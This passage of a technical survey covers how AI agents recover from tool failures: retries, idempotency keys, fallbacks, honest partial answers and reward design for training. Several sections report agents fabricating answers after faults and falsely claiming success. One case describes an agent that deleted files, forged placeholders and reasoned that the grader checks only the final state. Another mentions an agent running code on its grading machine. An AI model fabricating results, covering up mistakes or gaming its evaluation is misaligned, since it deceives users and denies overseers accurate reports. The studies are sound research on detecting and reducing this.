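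The right choice depends on what the service is for. A day-old product description does little harm, but a day-old account balance could let a customer spend the same money twice. AWS suggests that a payment system may have to prioritize consistency, while a real-time application may have to prioritize availability. If one write in a batch fails, the service can continue with the others, as long as it tells the caller which writes succeeded, which failed and why. An agent that receives only "partly completed" doesn't know which writes succeeded, much as it doesn't know after a timeout whether its request did.

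### The case against fallback paths

Amazon almost never uses fallback, which AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* defines as using a different mechanism to achieve the same result. The article's main example is an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had begun to show shipping speeds, which came from a supply chain database that couldn't handle the site's traffic. Each web server therefore had a cache and queried the database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months.

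1. The caches all failed at around the same time, and every web server turned to the database.
2. The database locked up under the load.
3. The web servers' processes all waited for the database, so the whole site went down.
4. Amazon's fulfillment centers needed the same database, and they stopped worldwide.

Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

A test with one broken cache would not have revealed the danger. Suppose 100 web servers each look up 100 shipping speeds per second and their caches answer 95% of the lookups, so the database receives 500 queries per second. One failed cache raises that to 595, which looks harmless, but if all of them fail, the database receives 10,000.

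AWS adds that a fallback path can fail too, and that a bug in it may stay hidden until engineers have forgotten how the code works. The fallback must also be worse than the main path in some way, or the service would use it all the time. Amazon prefers to make the main path more reliable, return the error to the caller, or send data to the servers before they need it.

AWS's guidance on graceful degradation also advises against fallback in general and says a degraded path should be tested and much simpler than the main one. Leaving out the shipping speeds meets that standard because it takes almost no code and adds no load. A more complicated fallback is worth having if the service uses it regularly in normal operation. AWS suggests running both paths all the time and choosing between their answers at random.

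An agent often improvises its fallback, so nobody may have tested the path it picks. If many agents switch to the same substitute, they can overload it, as the web servers did. The harness can reduce both risks by offering a short list of substitutes, sending each a small share of normal calls, and limiting how many calls each can receive at once.

### What a degraded result looks like for an agent

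Once the stopping rule ends the retries, an agent can switch to an equivalent tool, return part of the answer, or hand the task to a person. Suppose a finance manager asks for the company's total revenue in March, but the database for West, one of the company's four regions, is down.

| Response | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to an equivalent tool | Adds up West's March invoices in the accounting system, which holds the same records, and names that source | Takes West's figure from a sales forecast and reports it as revenue |
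| Return part of the answer | "North, South and East took $310,000. West is missing because its database is down, so this is not the company total." | "March revenue was $310,000." |
| Hand over to a person | "I couldn't get West's figure from the database or the accounting system. The West office would have to supply it. The other three figures are in the draft, which I have not sent." | "I'm not allowed to see revenue data." |

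The manager has no reason to check "March revenue was $310,000", just as nothing in the success reports that followed duplicated writes in Li's experiments gave a reason to check them. If another program reads the answer, the agent should leave the total empty rather than enter the partial sum.

Switching tools is riskier for writes than for reads. If a $40 charge times out and the agent retries it through a second payment provider, that provider won't recognize the first provider's idempotency key, so the customer may pay twice.

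The right response also depends on which routes remain. *Bench2Robust* (2026) separates tasks where the original route still works, tasks that require switching to another route, and tasks where every route is blocked and the agent should escalate. The benchmarks it builds on give no completion credit for the last group, so an agent that correctly escalates scores no better than one that invents an answer.

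### Finding another route

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can find a substitute on their own when a function fails. They turned a set of database questions into 830 tasks and 4,450 functions. Each task has at least two solutions with no functions in common, typically one function that answers the question directly and a chain of functions that gives the same result. The agent searches for functions by description. In the runs with faults, the researchers disabled the first function the agent tried and told the agent to try a different one.

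| Model | Correct without faults | Correct with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Larger models were generally more accurate, but they lost about as much to faults as smaller ones.

Much of this loss probably comes from failed searches rather than a failure to change plans. In 53% to 66% of the failed tasks, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to a question, faults reduced its accuracy only slightly. This supports giving agents a short list of substitutes.

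When the task was hopeless because only irrelevant functions were available, Llama 3.3 was much more likely to give up, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying.

A model that is good at switching to a substitute tool may still be bad at recognizing when a task can't be done. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes 300 cases in which a tool returned an error, a substitute was available, and the model had to plan the next step. Newer models chose the substitute more often, with GPT-5 at 76.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 76.7% and Gemini 3 Pro at 78.0%, compared with 42.3% for GPT-4o. But when the researchers removed a necessary tool and offered no substitute, GPT-5 rejected the task as unsolvable in 75% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 16%.

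### How often agents fabricate: RetryRealistic

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measured what agents report after a fault. Its testbed, RetryRealistic, has eight tools that work with real files, SQLite databases, a local web server and a restricted command line, so if the test denies access to a file, the operating system returns the error. Each of the 30 tasks has a known correct answer and an alternative way to reach it, and needs a minimum of two to seven tool calls, depending on the task.

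The team injected nine types of fault. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries, and the other six types never cleared. Four agents each attempted every suitable combination of task and fault three times, for 2,100 runs with faults. Another model then sorted the final answers into three groups:

- Correct answers, including those the agent reached by another route.
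- Fabricated answers, which state a wrong or unsupported value as fact.
- Honest failures, in which the agent reports that the data is unavailable, states no result or gives no answer at all.

| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

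Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so the recovery rate alone would be a poor guide to which agent to trust.

"Fabricated" is a broad label. In one run, a truncated read returned half of the rows, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue instead of the correct $48,750. It had added the numbers correctly but hadn't noticed that half were missing. The label also includes ordinary mistakes that an agent might have made even if no fault had occurred.

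The results varied even more by type of fault:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated or altered data that looks plausible | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
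| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

The 38.3% probably understates the danger of truncated data. In almost a third of those runs, the fault never occurred or changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%, so neither explains much by itself. A second experiment gives better evidence because the team kept the tasks and the faulty call the same and changed only the reply. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after an explicit denial. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between partial data and a denial was small (37% against 33%).

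### Why retrying and honesty go together

Agents that repeatedly retried a visibly failing call fabricated less often. These are the figures for faults that never clear:

| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

Kaynar and colleagues use this to argue that agents fabricate because of "silent ingestion", in which an agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. They argue against the idea that repeated failed retries cause the fabrication. The experiment with different replies supports their explanation, but the table doesn't show that retrying causes an agent to answer honestly.

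One problem is that the table counts a retry only when the agent repeats a visibly failing call. A call that returns truncated data appears to succeed, so runs with truncated or malformed data belong in the first row even if the agent repeated the call. These two types of bad data account for 648 runs and 177 fabrications. If all of those runs are in the first row, removing them lowers that row's fabrication rate from 20.7% to about 14%.

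A visible error could also explain both behaviors, since an agent that sees an error can retry and report it. When the fault was a denied permission or a required login, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% no matter how often the agent retried.

An agent that used all 20 of its allowed steps on the same failing call would count as an honest failure, even if it told the user nothing.

Finding out whether retrying has any effect would require assigning retries at random and comparing the answers. For partial or malformed data there is almost nothing to compare, because agents repeated the faulty call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs. In this testbed, a repeat would have returned the same bad data anyway.

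### Checking the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that supervises the agent and checks its final answer:

1. After an error appears, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent advice up to five times.
2. Before the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether the main values in its answer appear in any tool's output.
3. For sums, averages and counts, the code recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved.
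4. In the remaining cases, the stronger model checks that the answer addresses the original question.

If a check fails, the agent can revise its answer once. The monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its correct recovery fell by 5.7 percentage points. Some of the overall gain may come from the stronger model's advice rather than the checks, especially as that model's instructions included the right response to most of the injected faults. Supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls per run.

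The monitor helped least with truncated data, where the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs it never acted, because no error had appeared. The recalculation can't catch the $32,000 answer either, since that is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. Telling agents never to fabricate reduced the overall rate to 13.7% but did not help with truncated data, where the rate was 40%. Removing the agent's written reasoning raised the overall rate to 25.6%.

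The most direct remedy is for the tool to report what is missing, for example "40 of 80 rows returned". *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this would help. In its experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash called tools that always returned unusable data. When the reply had the status "error", none of the model's answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but the value was redacted, 45.3% were dishonest, meaning the model either stated a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the data broke off before the requested value, only 3.5% were dishonest, probably because a missing balance leaves the model nothing to report, whereas it can still calculate a total from half a table.

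Sethi and colleagues then required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Every tool call in the test had failed, so the experiment doesn't show how often this instruction would make a model reject good data. The instruction also seems unlikely to help an agent that treats an incomplete set of rows as complete.

Agents can be dishonest even when an error is visible. RetryRealistic's agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs after a denied permission. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the safety report for that model, the older model o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of browsing tasks with broken tools, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version. Models may be more likely to invent answers to web questions than to invent Sethi's account balances, because they can often produce a plausible answer to a web question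 from memory.

Silent failures also occur in real tools. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 scientific tools and traced most of the confirmed cases to partial gaps in the outside service or in the software that connects the agent to it.

### Handing over to a person

In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) examined how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 plan to involve people as problems accumulate. They gave the models 120 simulated healthcare scenarios, such as registering a patient, and added technical, human and staffing problems in three stages. The number of plans that required a person to complete the core task rose from 0 to 54 and then to 88.

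One registration agent planned to take the patient's name verbally, store it locally and pass it on to staff, which would preserve some of the work. But in the last stage, only 34 of the 120 plans stated a limit on what the agent could do. These were plans rather than completed handovers, and Bai and colleagues did not judge whether each plan was appropriate.

A person who takes over needs to know which steps are complete, what the agent has already tried, and which writes have an unknown outcome. The harness can supply most of this from its saved list of calls, but the model still has to summarize what the user asked for and which decisions remain.

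## Deciding whether training should reward these behaviors

Summarizing a half-finished task for the person who takes it over requires judgment, which training may improve. Stopping after three failed attempts requires only a counter. Most recovery behaviors lie somewhere in between, and there are four main answers to the question of which ones to train:

- Reward the behaviors by name, for example by giving an agent points for reusing an idempotency key. This position is a reconstruction. Some training studies penalize a few specific habits, such as repeating a call, but they don't propose rewards for the recovery patterns in general.
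- Train the agent to imitate recorded recoveries. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, argue for this in print.
- Reward only the final result, but train the agent on failures. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, do this in their reinforcement learning stage, and *Bench2Robust* defends part of the approach.
- Build the patterns into the harness and the tool contract, and train only the judgment that remains. This is also a reconstruction. Li argues for better tool contracts, but the experiments tested existing models and trained none.

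### Rewarding the behaviors by name

The best argument for rewarding these behaviors directly is that some harms rarely or never show up in the result. An agent that retries 50 times in a second and then succeeds gets the same result as one that waited, because the extra load falls on other users. Resending a timed-out charge without an idempotency key causes a double charge only if the original charge went through. If that happens 5% of the time, an outcome reward would reinforce the habit 19 times out of 20, while a reward for reusing the key would penalize it every time.

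The closest published examples are much narrower. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, trained an agent for a simulated shop's customer service desk. The main reward depends on whether the agent completed the task, and the training program subtracts points for specific faults:

- 0.15 for each consecutive identical tool call
- 0.1 for a malformed call
- 0.5 for changing a customer's records without first completing the required identity check

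The identity check is a useful model for recovery, since "check whether the charge went through before repeating it" has the same form.

SENTINEL generates new training tasks from the agent's own failures. After every 12 batches of attempts, a language model reviews a sample and describes recurring mistakes, such as choosing the wrong version of a product or leaving out a required step. Another component then writes as many as ten tasks that test those weaknesses. The tools work normally throughout, so the agent gets no practice with outages.

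SENTINEL raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 66.4% to 74.9%, while reinforcement learning on general tasks raised it to 69.0%. The difference was larger when the model had first learned from demonstrations, which brought it to 74.3%. General training then lowered its score to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the generally trained model may have started repeating tool calls or exploiting flaws in the reward. These experiments compare different training tasks, so they don't show whether the penalty for repeated calls reduced looping.

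That penalty would also work poorly for payments. A safe retry repeats the original request with the same key, so the agent loses 0.15 points. Adding "-retry1" to the key avoids the penalty but can charge the customer twice. *Bench2Robust* has a similar problem because its reward falls to zero when an agent makes four identical calls. A rule against repetition needs exceptions for safe retries and for checking on a long job, and those exceptions depend on the tool contract.

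Liu and colleagues' rule for deciding whether a retry is justified would be a better starting point, since it takes the contract into account. However, they present it as an evaluation, and no published training study appears to reward reusing idempotency keys. None of the training studies discussed here rewards the length of a wait either. Such a reward would mean little in a harness that gives the model no way to pause, because the model could only write that it was waiting.

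### Imitating recorded recoveries

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that an agent sometimes shows. Many of these studies use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method in which the model attempts each task several times and the training program compares the results. The weight given to each attempt, called its advantage, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

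Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts fail and get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

If an agent recovers from a fault in 2% of attempts, 85% of groups of eight attempts will contain no recovery to reward (0.98⁸). If imitating demonstrations first raises the recovery rate to 20%, only 17% of groups will contain none. This is the strongest reason to begin with demonstrations, even for a developer who plans to use outcome rewards later.

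PALADIN relies on demonstrations alone:

1. Software injects a fault into a tool-use task and cuts the record off at the first error.
2. GPT-5, acting as the teacher, writes the rest of the record. It has a dictionary of more than 55 failures with a remedy for each.
3. A smaller model learns to reproduce the completed records, with extra weight on the text that follows each "Recovery:" label. About 80% of the roughly 50,000 records contain a failure.
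4. When the trained agent meets an error, software finds the most similar failure in the dictionary and supplies its remedy.

The failures fall into seven classes. Most are mistakes by the model, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or inventing an argument, but the injected faults also include timeouts, server errors and denied permissions.

The table shows how often agents recovered in the paper's own benchmark. In CRITIC, a comparison method, a second model checks each tool call and chooses from prepared remedies.

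| Model | Original model | CRITIC | PALADIN without the dictionary at run time | Full PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 76.3% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 81.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 89.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 63.4% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training alone added 27 to 38 percentage points, and the dictionary added another 15 to 31. But in all four cases, CRITIC did better than the trained model did without its dictionary. The results support Vuddanti and colleagues' conclusion that recovery is learnable, but they also suggest that a list of remedies in the harness could provide much of the benefit without any training.

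The scores probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5 wrote the demonstrations, simulated the tools and graded the answers, and its grading guidelines listed the expected recovery for each error. The scores therefore partly measure how closely an agent follows the style of recovery it was trained on. The drop in false claims of success matters more for users. With Gemma, these fell from 71% of failures to 17%, although GPT-5 judged those too.

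An agent trained by imitation also learns its teacher's mistakes. The paper's catalogue of common errors includes sensible rules, such as stopping when permission is denied and giving up on a server error after three or four attempts. But its rule for a timeout is to retry with backoff because timeouts "are usually transient". The catalogue makes no exception for writes and doesn't mention idempotency keys. An agent that learned this rule would resend a timed-out charge. One of the published recovery examples also ends by recommending a retry with backoff for malformed requests, against Google's advice.

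The demonstrations cover timing only in words. GPT-5 simulates the tools, so an agent can describe an exponential backoff and receive a successful reply without any time passing.

### Learning from the agent's own errors

Recorded errors also become outdated as a model improves, because it stops making those mistakes and starts making others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues make this argument in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (2026), and instead generate recovery exercises from the model's current errors.

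Suppose the model calls a ticket tool with the status "opened" when the tool accepts only "OPEN". Ordinary GRPO only gives that attempt a low reward. Fission-GRPO adds the failed call and an error message to the conversation, then has the model make several new attempts from that point. For mistakes in meaning rather than format, a separate model writes the error message. That model receives the correct call, with instructions not to reveal it.

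The researchers tested this on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a benchmark of function calls in conversations of several turns. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| GRPO | 42.75% |
| Dr.GRPO, the best of the other methods | 44.88% |
| Fission-GRPO with one generic error message | 44.00% |
| Fission-GRPO with specific error messages | 46.75% |

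The headline gain of four points is over ordinary GRPO, which had already raised accuracy by 14 points. The gain over Dr.GRPO is less than two points, which could be chance on a benchmark of about 800 tasks. Compared with GRPO, the rate of recovery after an error rose by an average of 5.7 points and success without any error rose by 1.75, so most of the gain seems to come from recovery.

With the same number of training updates for each method, Fission-GRPO scored 46.75% and GRPO 41.75%, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. In a second comparison with fewer updates, the gap was 2.4 points. Most of the four-point gain came from specific error messages, while practice with the generic message accounts for only 1.25 points. Tool authors who write clear error messages may therefore help with training as well as everyday use.

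Fission-GRPO trains a model to repair its own invalid calls. In one example, a file had moved, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO invented an argument that the command didn't accept, while the Fission-GRPO model searched for the file before trying again. The method doesn't cover how long to wait before retrying, which idempotency key to send or when to give up. Its reward compares individual calls with a reference answer, so it doesn't depend only on the final outcome.

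### Rewarding results alone

An outcome reward doesn't require the developer to know the right recovery in advance. It also avoids the risk of rewarding a step that is only sometimes right. *Bench2Robust*, for example, has no reward for correct stopping because such a reward could teach an agent to stop too early.

ReTerm comes closest to training recovery on results alone. It trains agents that work in a Linux terminal, where a failed attempt can leave behind broken files and wrong settings. Training has two stages. The agent first imitates about 6,000 recoveries that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made from the agent's failed attempts. Reinforcement learning then works as follows:

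1. The agent attempts a task in a virtual machine.
2. If the attempt fails the tests, the software keeps the conversation and the state of the machine.
3. The agent makes 16 separate attempts to recover from that same state, with its failed attempt still in the history.
4. The reward depends only on whether each attempt passes the original tests.

This gives the agent direct practice with what Yang calls context contamination.

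On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks, the original Qwen3.5-9B model solved 20.2%. Imitation raised this to 25.8%, ordinary GRPO to 28.0%, and the full method to 34.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the full method solved about six more than ordinary GRPO, which could easily be chance. The improvement over the original model is better established, because it was also 16.4 points on a second terminal benchmark and 13.2 points on a benchmark of real software bugs. With three harnesses not used in training, the model improved by 6.7 to 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench, so what it learned doesn't depend on one harness.

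ReTerm mainly trains the repair of faulty commands and faulty work. It affects looping only through the choice of demonstrations. Xie and colleagues removed demonstrations in which the teacher repeated a failed action unchanged at least three times, but kept necessary waiting, such as checking whether a service had started. The agent could have learned to wait when necessary from these examples, but the experiments don't measure this.

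Restoring a saved virtual machine brings back its files, but it doesn't undo a real payment or email. Using this method for payments would require a simulated service whose records the software can restore along with the machine.

### What the injected faults teach

None of these experiments with outcome rewards has shown how an agent learns from tool failures it didn't cause. *Bench2Robust* tested this with Qwen3-4B on customer service tasks. Each call to a working tool had a 40% chance of a fault, up to five faults per task. Some tasks also blocked a tool completely, so the agent had to switch to another or give up.

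The original model completed 64.3% of the test tasks without faults and 20.1% with them. Training raised the completion rate with faults to 26.4% and left the rate without faults almost unchanged. The improvement is modest and comes from a single training run, but the test tasks were new to the model.

Training with faults can also go wrong. *Bench2Robust* reports that without a limit on how far the model could move from its starting point, training collapsed within 30 rounds, and more than 80% of the model's behavior became repetitive. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) injected a "tool is not available" message at random while training a 3-billion-parameter model. Its test results stayed about the same with faults in up to 5% of calls but dropped significantly at 10%. *Bench2Robust* used a much higher fault rate without losing performance on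 fault-free tasks, perhaps because it introduced harder situations gradually and mixed in fault-free attempts.

The kind of fault matters as much as the rate. In *Bench2Robust*, a call that returns a timeout or a server error never runs, so resending a timed-out write never creates a duplicate. The software also injects at most two faults in a row, even when they are authentication errors, unless it blocks a tool for the whole task. An agent can therefore succeed by repeating a rejected login, which would rarely work in practice.

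In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on requests with typos, duplicate tool names and misleading descriptions, but no tool failures. They then tested it on tasks where they made the first tool call fail. The training closed about 27% of the performance gap that such failures had caused, and they suggest that the model had learned to retry more persistently. But their scoring gives full credit for retrying with the correct tool after any of six errors, including denied access, and none for giving up. The result therefore shows that the model became more persistent, but not whether it can tell when retrying makes sense.

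The table summarizes what each study trained.

| Study | Repair | Timing | Key reuse | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PALADIN | Yes | In words only, with simulated tools | Absent from its catalogue of errors | Yes, by imitation |
| Fission-GRPO | Yes, of the model's own invalid calls | No | No | No |
| SENTINEL | Yes, of wrong choices and missing steps | No | No | Only a penalty for identical calls in a row |
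| ReTerm | Yes, of faulty commands and work | Possibly, from demonstrations that include waiting | No | Only by removing demonstrations that loop |
| *Bench2Robust* | Partly, along with retrying and switching tools | No | No | A penalty for repeated calls, but no reward for stopping correctly |

*Bench2Robust* comes from Amazon, so at least one large company has published work on reinforcement learning with injected tool failures. But it used small open models, and these studies don't show whether the leading AI laboratories train their own models this way.

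### Leaving the patterns to code

The first argument for putting the patterns in code is that training can't provide everything they need. Li's proof that lookups alone can't guarantee exactly-once success applies to every policy, including a perfectly trained one. A model also can't detect that 9,000 other agents are retrying the same tool, so it can't set a sensible retry budget for all of them. Supplying the missing guarantee or information requires a better tool contract or a shared harness.

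Code is also more consistent than a trained model. A model that has learned to reuse the original key 99% of the time will send a different one after about ten of every 1,000 timeouts. A harness that saves the key and attaches it to every retry makes that mistake only if it has a bug, which engineers can test for before release.

Capable models may need little training to benefit from a good contract. In Li's experiments, agents nearly always used idempotency keys once every write accepted them, and when lookups couldn't show what had happened, the contract mattered far more than the model.

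*Bench2Robust* provides the most direct comparison between training a model and giving it better information. Its alternative to training is a set of notes that the harness adds to the prompt. The notes list substitutes for each tool, give rules for retrying and escalating, and estimate how often tasks have recovered from each type of error. These are the success rates under faults:

| Qwen3-4B | Without notes | With notes |
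|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 26.4% | 40.8% |

The notes alone added 16.8 points, while training alone added 6.3. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the notes added 6.0 points and training added 4.1, a much smaller gap.

This comparison somewhat favors the notes, because the harness updated its estimates after each task using the benchmark's record of whether the agent had succeeded. A harness in normal use often lacks that information. Without updates, the notes still raised success from 23.2% to 37.8% on a larger set of tasks that included the training tasks. The substitutes and rules alone, most of which a developer could write by hand, raised it to 33.7% without any recovery statistics.

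Training and notes helped with different problems. For timeouts, the notes raised success by 20.0 points and training then added 5.6. For replies that contained wrong facts, the notes lowered success by 4.6 points, while training added 10.5. Written rules may work best when an error message identifies the problem, which would explain the difference, but the breakdown comes from one training run and has no error margins. *Bench2Robust* recommends combining the two.

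There are also good reasons not to rely on the harness alone. Many outside tools will never accept an idempotency key, and a developer may have no way to change them. Choosing a popular ready-made agent stack doesn't guarantee good recovery either, since the evidence that stacks differ was only suggestive in the MCP-Injector experiment. A company that trains models also can't control every harness its customers use, so it has more reason to train recovery into the model than a business that builds one agent around its own payment service.

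A protective harness can also make a model less careful. GPT-6 Sol seemed to check less carefully when Li's guard was available to do the checking. A model trained only with such a guard might behave badly in a harness without one. Developers could reduce this risk by training with several harnesses and stating clearly what each one will and won't do. This approach is untested for recovery, but ReTerm's gains under unfamiliar harnesses suggest that at least some learned recovery behavior carries over.

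### Dividing the work

The best place for each pattern depends on which part of the system has the necessary information and which part can enforce the rule. These may be different parts. For example, the harness has the saved idempotency key, but only the payment service can block a duplicate charge.

Judgment matters most where a rule would need to interpret language, such as when deciding whether a vague error calls for new arguments, whether a substitute answers the same question, or how to describe what is missing. PALADIN, Fission-GRPO, SENTINEL and ReTerm all trained some form of repair, which requires this kind of judgment. They provide little evidence about honest partial answers and none about reusing idempotency keys.

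The table applies this division to the six patterns, with the decision to retry separated from the spacing and number of retries.

| Pattern | Where the information is | What can enforce it | Judgment left to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Harness: past response times and the time left for the task. Tool contract: how long a request can stay in progress | Harness | Choosing a shorter plan when time is running out |
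| Decision to retry | Tool contract: whether a repeat is safe. Harness: earlier attempts and faults. Model: the meaning of the error message | Harness, by blocking unsafe repeats | Correcting bad arguments, interpreting vague errors and recognizing a reworded call as another attempt |
| Backoff, jitter and retry budget | Harness: retries by all its agents. Service: its total load | Harness, and the service through load shedding | Finding useful work to do during a wait |
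| Idempotency key | Harness: the saved key and request. Tool contract: how long keys last and what a repeat returns | Harness for sending the same key, service for carrying out the request once | Deciding whether the user wants a new action or a repeat, when the order number doesn't settle it |
| Circuit breaker | Harness: recent results from many agents | Harness | Choosing whether to wait, switch tools or finish without the tool |
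| Bulkhead | Harness: calls in progress and available workers | Harness | Almost none |
| Graceful degradation | Model: what the user needs. Harness: which tools are down. Tool contract: whether a result is complete | Harness in part, by offering tested substitutes and checking for missing data | Choosing an adequate substitute, stating what is missing and deciding when a person should take over |

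## Writing the reward and checking what the agent learned

Training can improve how the model makes the decisions left to it only if sound decisions receive more reward than lucky ones. The two can look identical after a timeout that leaves it unclear whether a write succeeded, so training requires simulated services that report what happened to each write to the training program but not to the agent.

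### Building the training environment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the faults, including timeouts where the write never ran, took effect, or will take effect later.
2. Hide the true outcome by returning the same message after the same delay in all three cases.
3. Keep a ledger of every effect, and let requests still in progress finish before closing it.
4. Score each attempt from the ledger and the agent's final report.
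5. Test the trained agent on faults that it never met in training.

Public bug reports mostly miss brief faults, so they are a poor guide to the mix of faults to use. The mix should also include bad data, which agents handle much worse than failed calls. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations by changing the replies from their tools. The configurations passed about 92% of the tests with execution faults but only about 48% of those with data-quality faults.

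To hide whether a write ran, Li's benchmark also advances the clock by the same amount in both cases. If the agent sends an invalid request, the service returns the real error and saves the fault for the next valid one. To check for leaks, Li compared the agents' first actions after a timeout. These were the same in 87% of matched pairs with different outcomes and 82% of repeat runs with the same outcome, so the agents apparently couldn't tell the outcomes apart.

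A fault injector can accidentally reveal which replies it injected. Iannillo and colleagues mark each injected reply with a header as a safety measure, and a training harness should remove such marks before the model reads the reply.

The ledger has to be somewhere the agent can't access. In an early version of *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, an agent ran its own code on the machine that graded it.

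### A reward for one timed-out charge

Suppose completing the task is worth V = 1, an honest handover to a person is worth e = 0.4, and each duplicate costs D. Let q be the fraction of timed-out writes that took effect or will do so later. An agent that resends the charge without a key always completes the task, but it creates a duplicate in a fraction q of cases. Its average reward is V − qD. Handing over earns 0.4 whatever happened to the charge, so it is better when

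1 − qD < 0.4, which means qD > 0.6

In RetryBench, two of three equally weighted situations lead to a duplicate, so q = 2/3 and D must exceed 0.9.

If timeouts in the training environment always mean that the write never ran, q is 0. Resending then earns a reward of 1 however large D is, so the agent learns to retry blindly. When q is 1, meaning the write always ran, the agent learns to treat every timeout as a success.

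The reward also needs a penalty F for falsely reporting success. Without it, an agent that simply declares the charge complete is right in two cases out of three and earns 0.67 on average, more than it would for an honest handover. At q = 2/3, F must exceed 0.8 for the handover to earn more. Code can check the report if the agent has to submit it in a fixed form, as in Li's benchmark.

The table covers the case where D = 2, F = 1, the three outcomes are equally likely, and lookups are up to date but don't show pending charges.

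| Response to the timeout | Never ran | Took effect | Will take effect later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look first, hand over if the charge is missing | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Hand over at once | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Look first, resend without a key if it is missing | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.33 |
| Report success without looking | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
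| Resend at once without a key | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.33 |

An empty lookup rules out charges that have already taken effect. This lowers q from 2/3 to 1/2, so the penalty D needed to deter a resend rises from 0.9 to 1.2. With D = 1, the agent would learn to look up the charge and resend if it finds nothing, the behavior that caused most of the late-commit duplicates in Li's experiments.

A reward based only on the final state may miss a duplicate. If the agent charges the customer twice and refunds one payment, the account shows $40 and the agent earns 1. The ledger shows both charges, so a reward based on the ledger gives the same attempt −1 when D = 2. Final-state scoring also rewards attempts that succeed by luck. When Liu and colleagues labelled the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", 11 of the 41 correct outcomes came from unjustified retries that happened to do no harm.

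*Tmax* (2026) describes a trained terminal agent that covered up its mistake. It accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice data by hand. In its reasoning, the agent noted that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". The attempt scored zero, but it could have earned a reward under a weaker check.

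### How training can cancel the penalty

If only 5% of timed-out writes in training took effect, the rule above requires D > 12. But with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, even D = 20 may not be enough.

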